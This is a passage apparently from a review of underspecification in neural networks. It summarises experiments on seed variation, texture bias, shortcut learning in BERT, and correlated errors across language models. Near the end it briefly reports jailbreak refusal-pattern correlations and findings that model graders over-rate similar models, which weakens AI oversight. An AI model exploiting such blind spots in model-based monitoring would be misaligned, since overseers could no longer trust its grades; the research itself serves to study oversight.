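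Teney and colleagues conclude that simplicity bias comes from the choice of architecture and is not an inevitable effect of gradient descent. This agrees with Mingard and colleagues' finding that most of the bias exists before training. Teney and colleagues also suggest why different architectures have so much in common. On standard image tasks, their method arrived at functions very similar to ones already in wide use, and they argue that researchers had found these by trial and error on the same kind of task. If so, the agreement between the three architectures of Scimeca and colleagues is weaker evidence of a general law than it appears, because people selected all three for doing well on similar problems.

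The collage experiment suggests that architecture alone doesn't determine which feature a network uses. Networks with the activation function designed for photographs used the photographs, but came to rely mainly on the digits if training went on long enough. The abundance argument alone doesn't predict this effect of training time. These networks also never became as accurate on photographs as networks trained on pictures in which only the photograph was informative. A developer who wanted the harder feature would need to choose both the right activation function and the right time to stop training.

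Grokking also depends on the activation function. Teney and colleagues designed activation functions for tasks such as modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder), and the long delay before the network learned the rule largely disappeared. Some of these networks got worse with further training, while the ReLU networks did not once they had learned the rule. The end point that seemed inevitable in Hubinger's example may therefore be typical of ReLU networks rather than of training in general.

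Starting weights and architecture can both affect which feature a network uses, but it is hard to say how much each contributes outside these small experiments. *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the inductive biases of neural networks as "poorly understood".

### A reliable choice and the intended one

None of this evidence suggests that the feature a network learns to use will be the one people wanted. The networks that used 1 feature out of 250 were about as reliable as networks get, but as with the camels, nothing in the data indicated which feature was the right one.

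Ordinary image classifiers often rely on an object's texture where people would use its shape. In a comment on Hubinger's post, TurnTrout blames the training data. Engineers usually train these networks on small, randomly chosen crops of each picture, which show plenty of a cat's fur but seldom its outline. With larger crops, he says, networks reliably learn shape. Hubinger replies that it makes little sense to ask whether data or inductive biases matter more, since the result always depends on both. He seems right, but if TurnTrout's account is correct, both ways of cropping lead to a repeatable choice, and only larger crops lead to the one people would make.

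He also concedes that a preference for simplicity is not enough to give a model the right goal. He thinks people and networks may well share most of their inductive biases, because anything that learns successfully from the real world needs some preference for simple explanations. But these shared biases would not determine which of two fairly simple goals a network learns.

Teney and colleagues could get their networks to use the photographs because they had validation pictures in which the photograph and the digit pointed to different labels, and they knew which label to count as correct. An engineer who had such pictures could also add some to the training set. The method offers no obvious way to choose between two features when both match the label in every labelled example.

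## Image classifiers retrained from scratch

Researchers cannot set the difficulty of each feature in real photographs, so they have to study image classifiers by observing how they behave. Some retrain the same network many times and compare the resulting models on unfamiliar pictures. Others make pictures in which two features point to different labels, and check which feature determines a network's prediction.

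### Fifty runs of one network

D'Amour and colleagues first checked that their retrained models scored about the same on held-out data. They then compared the models on stress tests to see how much the scores varied and whether they varied more than chance would explain. They also checked whether the models with slightly better held-out scores did better on the stress tests. If so, an engineer could keep the model with the best held-out score.

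The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The copies differed only in their seed. The researchers also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger collection of images, on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the new starting weights.

One stress test, ImageNet-C, adds artificial damage, such as blur or pixelation, to the ImageNet test photographs. Another, ObjectNet, contains new photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions. The table gives the mean accuracy for each set of runs, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. The ImageNet-C results are for the strongest damage setting.

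| Test pictures | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 fine-tunings |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.759 (0.001) | 0.862 (0.001) |
| Pixelated | 0.197 (0.024) | 0.555 (0.008) |
| Contrast changed | 0.091 (0.008) | 0.462 (0.019) |
| Motion blur | 0.100 (0.007) | 0.515 (0.008) |
| Brightness changed | 0.607 (0.003) | 0.723 (0.002) |
| ObjectNet | 0.259 (0.002) | 0.520 (0.005) |

The standard deviations in brackets are evidence that some failures vary from run to run. Before rounding, the standard deviation of ResNet-50's accuracy is 0.11 percentage points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 2.4 points on pixelated ones, about 22 times as large. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, we would expect the best of 50 runs to get about 25% of the pixelated photographs right and the worst about 14%. D'Amour and colleagues found no reliable correlation between a run's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its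 accuracy on damaged ones, so ordinary accuracy would not help an engineer find the runs that handle damaged photographs better.

Pixelating the pictures lowers the mean accuracy of the ResNet-50 runs by 56 points, and every run loses accuracy. An engineer who trained 50 networks and kept the one that was most accurate on pixelated pictures would probably recover only about a tenth of the loss, so most of it is common to all the runs. The pictures are still recognisable, and another network, BiT, avoids much of the loss by labelling more than half of them correctly.

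BiT loses less accuracy than ResNet-50 on every stress test, but its runs vary more than ResNet-50's on pictures with changed contrast and on ObjectNet. Part of the reason may be that a network with 9% accuracy has little room to vary. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that underspecification may account for a larger share of the improvement still available off-distribution as models grow.

### Equal scores on ObjectNet

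The 50 ResNet-50 runs have similar accuracy on ObjectNet, averaging 25.9% with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, but two runs chosen at random give different labels to 50.9% of the pictures. On ImageNet, two runs disagree on 16.0% of pictures. ObjectNet covers only some of ImageNet's categories, so a fairer comparison uses ImageNet photographs from those categories alone. Two runs disagree on 24.5% of these, about half the rate on ObjectNet.

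The same figures put a lower limit on how many mistakes the runs share. Two runs agree on a picture if both are right or if both give the same wrong label. On average, two runs agree on 49.1% of ObjectNet pictures and can both be right on at most 25.9%, so they must give the same wrong label to at least 23.2%. That is nearly a third of a typical run's errors. On ImageNet, two runs must give the same wrong label to at least 8.1% of the pictures.

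BiT, the larger model, makes fewer mistakes on ObjectNet, but two runs share errors on at least 22.7% of the pictures, or nearly half of a typical run's errors. All 30 runs started from the same pretrained weights, so some of these shared mistakes may come from that one pretraining run.

### Is the spread just noise?

Most test scores vary a little from seed to seed. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) makes a strong case that this variation means nothing on ordinary test data. Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points. He then split the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs beat the average by only 0.02 points.

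The lucky seeds happened to do well on particular test pictures. Jordan found that getting one picture wrong barely changes a run's chance of getting another wrong. For example, 36.2% of runs labelled one picture correctly and 60.7% labelled a second correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 21.97% of runs should get both right, and 21.83% did.

This gives a way to separate noise from real differences in quality. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of runs that get picture $i$ wrong. If errors on different pictures are unrelated, each picture is like a separate biased coin, and the error rate on a test set of $n$ pictures varies between runs with variance

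$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

Any variance beyond this means that some runs are better than others on the whole distribution from which the pictures came. Jordan proves that the following is an unbiased estimate of the real variance:

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{err}_S) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right),$$

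where $\mathrm{err}_S$ is a run's error rate on the test set. For CIFAR-10, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and coin flips alone would give 0.145. That leaves a real standard deviation of about 0.033 points, which hardly anyone would care about.

Jordan then trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet and tested them on several sets of pictures.

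| Test pictures | Estimated real standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, collected to match ImageNet | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many sketch-like pictures | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

The objection therefore holds for familiar inputs but not for shifted ones, as Jordan himself points out. He estimates that a group of 50 runs will on average include two whose true accuracies on sketches differ by more than a percentage point. His figure for ObjectNet is also close to the standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points that D'Amour and colleagues found with a different network.

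Noise can't explain the result on pixelated pictures either. D'Amour and colleagues observed a standard deviation in accuracy of 2.4 points. With 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's test set and a mean accuracy of 19.7%, unrelated errors could produce a standard deviation of at most 0.18 points.

A seed that does well on one kind of unfamiliar picture doesn't necessarily do well on another, so no seed seems to be robust in general. Among Jordan's 1,000 networks, accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch explained 14% of the variance in accuracy on ImageNet-R, which has similar pictures, but only 0.1% of the variance in accuracy on ObjectNet.

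A tiny change to the starting weights can change which mistakes a network makes. Jordan trained two CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in a single starting weight, which was multiplied by 1.001 in one of them. After long training, they disagreed on 5.14% of test pictures, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. Recording the seed lets an engineer repeat a run exactly, but the network's particular mistakes are still arbitrary.

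Jordan says nobody knows why variance appears with shifted data, but he cites a theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who analysed logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. Variance could arise, for example, if one input is always zero in training. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weight on this input stays at its random starting value. The weight has no effect until the input is no longer zero, and then each run responds differently. Networks are more complicated, but sketches may well activate combinations of features that photographs almost never do.

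### Using disagreement to estimate accuracy

If disagreement between runs rises off-distribution, an engineer might hope to use it to measure how often the runs are wrong. On familiar data there is a good reason for this, which Jordan reproduces from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. Suppose that the runs are well calibrated as a group, so that if 30% of them call a picture a cat, there is a 30% chance that it is one. Take a picture for which a share $q_c$ of runs choose each class $c$. The true class is then $c$ with probability $q_c$, and a randomly chosen run is wrong with probability

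$$\sum_c q_c(1-q_c).$$

Two randomly chosen runs also disagree with exactly this probability. The disagreement rate therefore equals the error rate, and the engineer can measure disagreement without labels.

When runs make the same mistakes, their disagreement rate can underestimate their error rate. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 runs disagree on 50.9% of pictures but are wrong on 74.1%. An engineer who used disagreement to estimate error would conclude that they were right about half the time, when they are right about a quarter of the time. The difference between the two rates means that two runs make the same mistake on at least 23.2% of pictures. The difference is much smaller on ImageNet, where the runs disagree on 16.0% of pictures and are wrong on 24.1%.

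### A camera that was not in the training data

D'Amour and colleagues also tested networks meant for clinics, including one that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They fine-tuned it ten times from the same pretrained weights and tested each version on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data. The quality of the diagnoses varied more between runs on the new camera than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that this was not because there were fewer images from the new camera ($p = 0.007$). Two of the models gave similarly reliable probabilities on the four familiar camera types but differed in reliability on the new one. A clinic with the new camera could get a noticeably different system depending on which run the developer shipped.

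Their evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten models for diagnosing skin conditions differed more in accuracy on some skin types than they did overall. But of the four skin types tested separately, only one showed more variation than chance would readily explain ($p = 0.03$), and one such result in four tests is not very surprising. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

Another experiment used 1,000 linear models that predict pressure inside the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so a model can use any one of them as a stand-in for the group, and each model used a different selection. The models were about equally accurate for British people like those in the training data. Their accuracy varied far more for people classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the models' accuracy on the two groups was only 0.135.

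### Texture where people see shape

These retraining experiments show how much accuracy all the runs lose, but not which feature is responsible. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested one possible feature, texture, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used an algorithm that repaints one picture in the style of another to make images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They started from pictures that four ImageNet networks had all classified correctly, and produced 1,280 images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose a category. The researchers gave them neutral instructions and told them there was no right or wrong answer.

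Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape. Most of the networks' answers matched the texture: 82.8% for VGG-16, 77.9% for ResNet-50, 68.8% for GoogLeNet and 57.1% for AlexNet. A substantial fraction of answers from both people and networks matched neither.

Texture is very useful for classifying ImageNet photographs. A modified ResNet-50 that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show most outlines, had the right label among its top five predictions for 70.0% of the photographs. The ordinary ResNet-50 reached 92.9%.

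A ResNet-50 can also learn shape. The researchers repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures classified by shape rather than texture 81% of the time.

This doesn't settle whether the preference for texture comes from structural conflict or from an inductive bias. The network that relied on shape scored only 60.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1% for the usual ResNet-50. The lower score doesn't establish a conflict, because that network never saw an ordinary photograph in training. Another network, trained on both repainted and ordinary pictures and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones, scored 76.7%. If it had relied on shape, it would have shown that a shape-based solution can fit ImageNet just as well. But the later paper on error consistency by Geirhos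 and colleagues reports that, of three networks trained on repainted pictures, two classified by shape only 34.7% and 20.5% of the time. It seems that the networks relied on ordinary textures again once these were available.

The texture study used only one trained network per architecture, so it didn't measure how much the preference for texture varies between seeds. All four networks favored texture over shape despite their different designs and starting weights, though AlexNet did so only slightly.

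### Different architectures, the same mistakes

Two networks that both prefer texture could still fail on different pictures. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compared mistakes picture by picture in the error-consistency paper. They used kappa, which measures how much errors overlap beyond what chance would produce. They tested 16 standard ImageNet networks and CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system. When a picture's shape and texture conflicted, they counted the shape as the right answer.

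| Pair | Kappa |
|---|---|
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet and a person | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |

ResNet-50 and CORnet-S each got about 18% of these pictures right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on about 70% of the pictures. A kappa of 0.711 means they did so on about 91%. When one network got a picture right, the other did too about three times in four, rather than the roughly one in five expected by chance.

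The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with each other in all three experiments with unusual pictures, which also included line drawings and silhouettes. Networks from the same family had the most similar errors on average, but the highest kappa, 0.793, was between two networks from different families, one with 18 layers and one with 121. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that ensembles of such networks may be less useful than people would like.

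All these networks learned from ImageNet, which is probably a large part of why they make similar mistakes, since Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that classifiers trained on very different data make more varied mistakes. The ResNet-50 trained on repainted pictures also made more human-like errors, with a kappa of 0.195. These measurements cover convolutional networks from 2012 to 2019, so they can't be assumed to hold for current vision models.

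Kappa records only whether each answer is right or wrong, so networks with different designs can have similar errors by this measure even though two runs of a single design disagree on half of ObjectNet. Suppose that two runs, each 25.9% accurate on ObjectNet, had a kappa of 0.7. One would be right and the other wrong on only about 11% of the pictures. On about another 39%, they would give two different wrong labels. An engineer comparing the labels would still get a useful warning on half the pictures, but on most of those neither run would be right.

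### When the order of the examples matters

Differences between runs can be much larger than a few points. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023) trained networks to judge whether two objects in a picture were identical. They got their best results by fine-tuning CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with captions, rather than training from scratch. They fine-tuned it on one kind of object and then tested it on others.

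Tartaglini and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer on pairs of squiggles. Over five runs, its median accuracy was 99.6% on new squiggles and at least 96.7% on each of three unfamiliar kinds of image: handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. But one of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on handwritten characters, two of the five runs did much worse than the others on all three kinds of image that were unfamiliar to it. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so according to Tartaglini and colleagues the only thing that varied was how the training examples were grouped into batches. They conclude that the order of the examples can determine whether a network finds the general rule.

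The high medians don't rule out that the weak runs were also worse on familiar objects, so this is less clear evidence of underspecification than the 50 ResNet-50 runs. The difference is still hard to dismiss as noise, because the same runs did worse on three separate test sets.

The study also found a failure that most runs shared. In the set of coloured shapes, objects that were not identical differed in colour, texture and shape at once, so a network could solve the task by comparing any one of these. The vision transformer fine-tuned on this set had a median accuracy of 100% on new coloured shapes but 50.0% on squiggles, the score expected from guessing, so at least three of the five runs scored no better than guessing on squiggles. When two objects had the same colour and texture but different shapes, the median run called them "same" 89% of the time. After fine-tuning on plain grey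 shapes, the median was 2%.

This fits the results with artificial data, where every run used the easiest feature if there was one. Colour and texture seem to have been easy features here, and the network relied on them whenever they were available. With squiggles it had to compare shapes, and all but one of the five runs learned to do so in a way that carried over to new objects. Five runs are too few to tell how common such failures are, since one failure in five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the true rate.

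## Language models fine-tuned or pretrained many times

Each of the 50 ResNet-50 runs began from new random weights. Researchers who study language models usually start from one pretrained model and repeat only the fine-tuning, because pretraining takes far more compute. A few have repeated the pretraining too, and their results suggest that repeating only the fine-tuning can miss much of the variation.

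### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times on the MNLI dataset. Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must decide whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights. The seed set only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

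On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, a pair of runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples. Both runs can be right on at most about 84%, so they must give the same wrong label to at least 9%, more than half of a typical run's errors. Every run got the same 526 of the 9,815 examples wrong, although McCoy and colleagues note that some of these are arguably mislabeled.

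They then tested the models on HANS, a collection of sentence pairs that targets three shortcuts. The first is word overlap, which means assuming that a premise implies any hypothesis that uses only the premise's words. This is often right, as when "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him", but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". The other two shortcuts are narrower versions of the first. One assumes that a premise implies any unbroken sequence of its words, and the other that it implies any complete grammatical unit within it, such as a clause.

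The table shows accuracy on the pairs for which each shortcut gives the wrong answer, so a model that always followed the shortcut would score 0%.

| Shortcut | Example of the mistake | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Unbroken sequence | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 1% | 5% | 14% |
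| Grammatical unit | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 3% | 13% | 24% |

The best run scored 55% on pairs where word overlap gives the wrong answer, which is better than it looks. Guessing would score about 50% on these pairs, but it would also score about 50% on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer, and every run scored at least 93% on those.

The 100 runs therefore made both run-specific and shared errors. Errors caused by word overlap varied widely with the seed, while unbroken sequences led to errors most of the time in every run.

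Smaller groups of sentences show the contrast more clearly. When the hypothesis swapped subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across runs. When the premise was in the passive voice and the hypothesis did not follow, as in the example with the doctor and the actor, no run scored above 4%. The runs also accepted at least 99% of the passive pairs in which the hypothesis did follow, so they answered "yes" to passive pairs almost regardless of who had done what to whom.

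The averages in the table can also hide variation. The runs look fairly consistent on grammatical units, but accuracy varied from 14% to 70% on one group within that category, where the task is to decide whether a sentence such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" implies that the senators ran. Accuracy never exceeded 3% on sentences that joined two clauses with "or".

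McCoy and colleagues suggest that training is about equally likely to reach many different solutions, so small differences in the seed determine which one a run reaches. They propose stronger inductive biases to make runs more consistent. Greater consistency would not necessarily improve accuracy, since the runs already agreed on passive sentences and were nearly always wrong about them. They also propose training on more kinds of sentence, which could improve both consistency and accuracy.

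In an earlier experiment, Liška and colleagues trained 5,000 recurrent networks on an artificial task. Most failed to combine what they had learned in new ways, but a small number succeeded. A researcher who trained only ten could easily have concluded that no such network would succeed.

### Groups of runs that share a strategy

The range from 5% to 55% might mean that the runs rely on word overlap to varying degrees, or that they have learned a few distinct strategies. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups among the same 100 models by mixing their weights. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two models, the mixtures are

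$$\theta_\alpha = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

They measured the loss $L$ of each mixture on held-out MNLI examples. The height of the barrier between the two models is the most by which a mixture's loss exceeds the weighted average of the two models' own losses:

$$\max_{\alpha}\big[L(\theta_\alpha) - \alpha L(\theta_A) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\big].$$

Juneja and colleagues defined the distance between two models as the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between them, and used these distances to sort the models into two groups. Barriers between models in the same group tended to be low, but a mixture of two models from different groups often did worse than either original.

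The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the pairs that break the word-overlap shortcut, while the other 88 averaged 30.1%. The smaller group seems to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger group is more sensitive to grammar, but this makes it more likely to use the grammatical-unit shortcut, so neither group learned what people intended.

The means and standard deviations that Juneja and colleagues report imply that group membership accounts for only about 30% of the variance in word-overlap accuracy. Most of the rest is within the larger group.

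The 12 models averaged 83.9% on MNLI and the others 84.4%, so the 12 could just be slightly worse in general. Juneja and colleagues argue against this by pointing out that every one of the 12 was at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger group's mean on word overlap, but only 1 standard deviation below it on MNLI. This is not very convincing, because the gap between the two groups' means is larger on MNLI (2.5 standard deviations) than on word overlap (1.9). The result for grammatical units is better evidence that the groups differ in more than overall quality, because models that avoided that shortcut tended to do worse on MNLI.

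More training probably wouldn't have changed the smaller group's strategy. Juneja and colleagues followed 100 other runs as they learned to recognise duplicate questions, and again found two groups. Runs near the boundary sometimes drifted towards the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved further into their own group.

Juneja and colleagues could also predict word-overlap accuracy from barriers measured on the training data alone. An engineer could use such barriers to discover that runs had learned different strategies, without first devising a stress test to distinguish them. The engineer could not tell from the barriers which strategy was right, and if every run had learned the same shortcut, the runs might form only one group.

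The groups also depend on how the model was pretrained and fine-tuned. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer, with a slightly different objective. Its fine-tuned versions did much better on word overlap and formed no clear groups. BERT's groups largely disappeared when Juneja and colleagues trained the small classifier first and then the whole network. They note that this makes the models more alike, and so less useful as an ensemble.

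### Six runs of a speech model

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found a similar pattern in a speech recogniser built around a language model with 2 billion weights, which is newer and larger than BERT. They fine-tuned it on 460 hours of audiobook recordings with six random seeds and measured the word error rate, roughly the share of words a model transcribes wrongly. The six runs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out audiobook recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many volunteers. The run with the lowest error rate on audiobooks had the highest on Common Voice.

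Error rates usually vary more on harder material, so Ginjala and colleagues divided the standard deviation between runs by the mean error rate. This ratio was 1.1% on clear audiobook recordings, 4.7% on harder ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty explains some of the increase, but the change in the kind of recording seems to matter more.

Every trained weight had the same starting value in every run, so the seed could affect only the order of the examples and *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Turning dropout off left 78% of the variation between seeds in the main measure, the gap in error rates between ethnic groups. The order of the examples is probably the main cause, as it was for the networks that learned to compare shapes, but small differences in the hardware's calculations could also have contributed.

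The variation affected some people more than others. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group, and their rate varied by 4.68 points across the six runs. A researcher who trained only one model and calculated the usual 95% interval from its test recordings would have reported an interval only 1.76 points wide. That interval accounts for the limited set of test recordings but not for the chance that another run would perform differently on the same speakers.

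Using 960 hours of more varied recordings reduced the influence of the seed on most of the fairness measures. But when Ginjala and colleagues added only more clear recordings, going from 100 to 460 hours, the variation between seeds grew by 37%. Three runs of a version with an 8-billion-weight language model differed by 0.06 points on audiobooks and 2.66 on Common Voice, but three runs are too few to show that larger models vary less.

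### Pretraining from a new seed

In each of these experiments, all the runs started from the same pretrained model, which was the source of most of their abilities. McCoy and colleagues guessed that BERT would vary even more if they also repeated the pretraining, and D'Amour and colleagues found that reliance on shortcuts changed with the pretraining seed.

Repeated pretraining is expensive, so the public collections consist of fairly small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) lists several earlier collections, including MultiBERTs, which has 25 versions of BERT. The largest models it mentions are ten unreleased versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights each. The paper's own collection has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text.

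Runs of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions but often gave different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which they calculated from the answers chosen, not from whether each answer was right. Kappa was about 0.5 by the end of training. If each run chose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 would mean two runs gave the same answer to about 62% of the questions.

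Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy. Both were among the largest models, and their training loss had jumped suddenly. An engineer would probably notice such failures without a stress test, since they show up in ordinary measurements.

Agreement between the runs was higher early in training, when kappa reached about 0.7. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, studied how this changes, using five of the ten runs at each size. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If two runs assign probabilities $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ to each token $s$, the difference between them is

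$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\log\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

This is zero when the runs make identical predictions, and it grows as they diverge. Fehlauer and colleagues averaged it over pairs of runs and 4,662 positions in held-out text. They found four phases:

| Training steps | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | All runs gave every token about the same probability, and the difference between runs hardly changed |
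| 16 to 256 | The runs became much more alike as they learned how common each token is |
| 256 to 2,000 | They moved apart as they began to use the preceding words |
| After 2,000 | The larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest hardly did |

Each run's predictions improved throughout, even while the runs were diverging. The runs agreed most when they had learned little beyond how often each token occurs, so their agreement at that stage was not evidence of language understanding.

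In the last phase, the runs agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they differed more at the end of training than at the start. The text came from the training distribution, but the data contain little information about rare words, so the result is consistent with the idea that runs diverge where the data constrain them less.

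Larger models might continue to converge, but results from models with up to 410 million weights are weak evidence about models thousands of times larger. One of the five runs that Fehlauer and colleagues used at the largest size was also one of the two that van der Wal and colleagues identified as unusual, which may have made models of that size look less alike than they normally are.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared models' refusal patterns after safety training. The average correlation was 0.984 between models from the same pretraining run, 0.811 between models that shared only their pretraining data, and 0.779 between models that shared neither.

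Fine-tuning one pretrained model ten times captures only part of the variation that training can produce. An engineer can use those runs to estimate how much the fine-tuning seed matters for that model, but not how much results vary between pretraining runs.

The ensemble misses more variation in some behaviours than in others. BERT's accuracy on swapped subjects and objects ranged from 0% to 66% when only the fine-tuning seed varied, but the refusal patterns hardly changed until the pretraining seed changed. The same concern applies to reward models, because developers usually make them by fine-tuning a pretrained language model.

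### The same wrong answers from different companies

An engineer could instead build an ensemble from models made by different companies. These models are pretrained separately and usually differ in architecture and data, so it would be reasonable to expect their mistakes to vary more.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and 14,042 questions.

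When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on average 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions and 60% of the time on HELM. If they had picked among the wrong options at random, the figures would have been 13% and 33%. Comparing two models' answers would not reveal these shared errors.

Some pairs of models almost always agreed when both were wrong. On HELM, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting the two models.

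They also estimated which characteristics of a pair of models go with more agreement. On the Hugging Face questions, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. On HELM, being from the same company added only 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. By their estimates, two models of average accuracy from different companies would agree on 60% of the HELM questions both got wrong, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate would agree on 74%. On the Hugging Face questions, the same increase in accuracy would raise agreement only from about 40% to 45%.

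In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They used a measure that distinguishes between different wrong answers, whereas error consistency treats two models as alike when they are wrong on the same questions, even if their answers differ.

The measure of Goel and colleagues, called CAPA, uses the formula for kappa but defines observed and expected agreement differently. The observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to the probabilities it assigns. If $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right answer, and each question has $n$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

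$$c^p_{exp} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{n-1}.$$

Suppose two models always answer with full confidence and are right on the same 70% of a set of four-option questions. On the other 30%, they choose different wrong answers from each other. Their error consistency is 1, because they are right and wrong on the same questions. Their CAPA is only about 0.38, because the observed agreement is 0.70 and the expected agreement is $0.49 + 0.09/3 = 0.52$, which gives $0.18/0.48$. If they also chose the same wrong answers, their CAPA would be 1.

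The trend with capability is worrying, but some of it could come from the questions. Many of the questions that two very accurate models both miss may have a mistake in the answer key or one especially tempting wrong option, and models could agree on those without sharing a deeper fault. Kim and colleagues' random baseline also assumes that all the wrong options are equally attractive, which they rarely are. The leaderboards date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to the newest models.

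Whatever its cause, the agreement is a problem when one model grades another. A grader that would give the same wrong answer will mark it as correct. Kim and colleagues found that models used as graders overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company.

Goel and colleagues had nine graders mark 39 models' answers to questions with known solutions, which the graders could not see. The grades had an average correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between grader and model. Accuracy explains some of this, because more accurate models deserve higher grades and also tend to be more similar to a good grader. But when they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, even though the Llama model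 was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

Errors that models share can also affect job applicants. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the quarter of applicants that a language model ranks highest. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If the rankings had been random and independent, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. Some applicants may have been poorly qualified, so shared errors may not explain the whole difference. Still, applying to employers that used different models helped these applicants much less than one might expect.

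### Repeated answers from one model

The variance that Hägele and colleagues measured has a different source, since it comes from repeated answers by a single model. For a set of questions $q_i$, they define a model's error-incoherence as

$$\frac{\sum_i \mathrm{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \mathrm{Error}(q_i)}.$$

A value of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a value of 1 means its mistakes are entirely inconsistent.

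The experiments used Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, which were current in the summer of 2025, and usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. In every case, incoherence was higher on questions the models reasoned about for longer.

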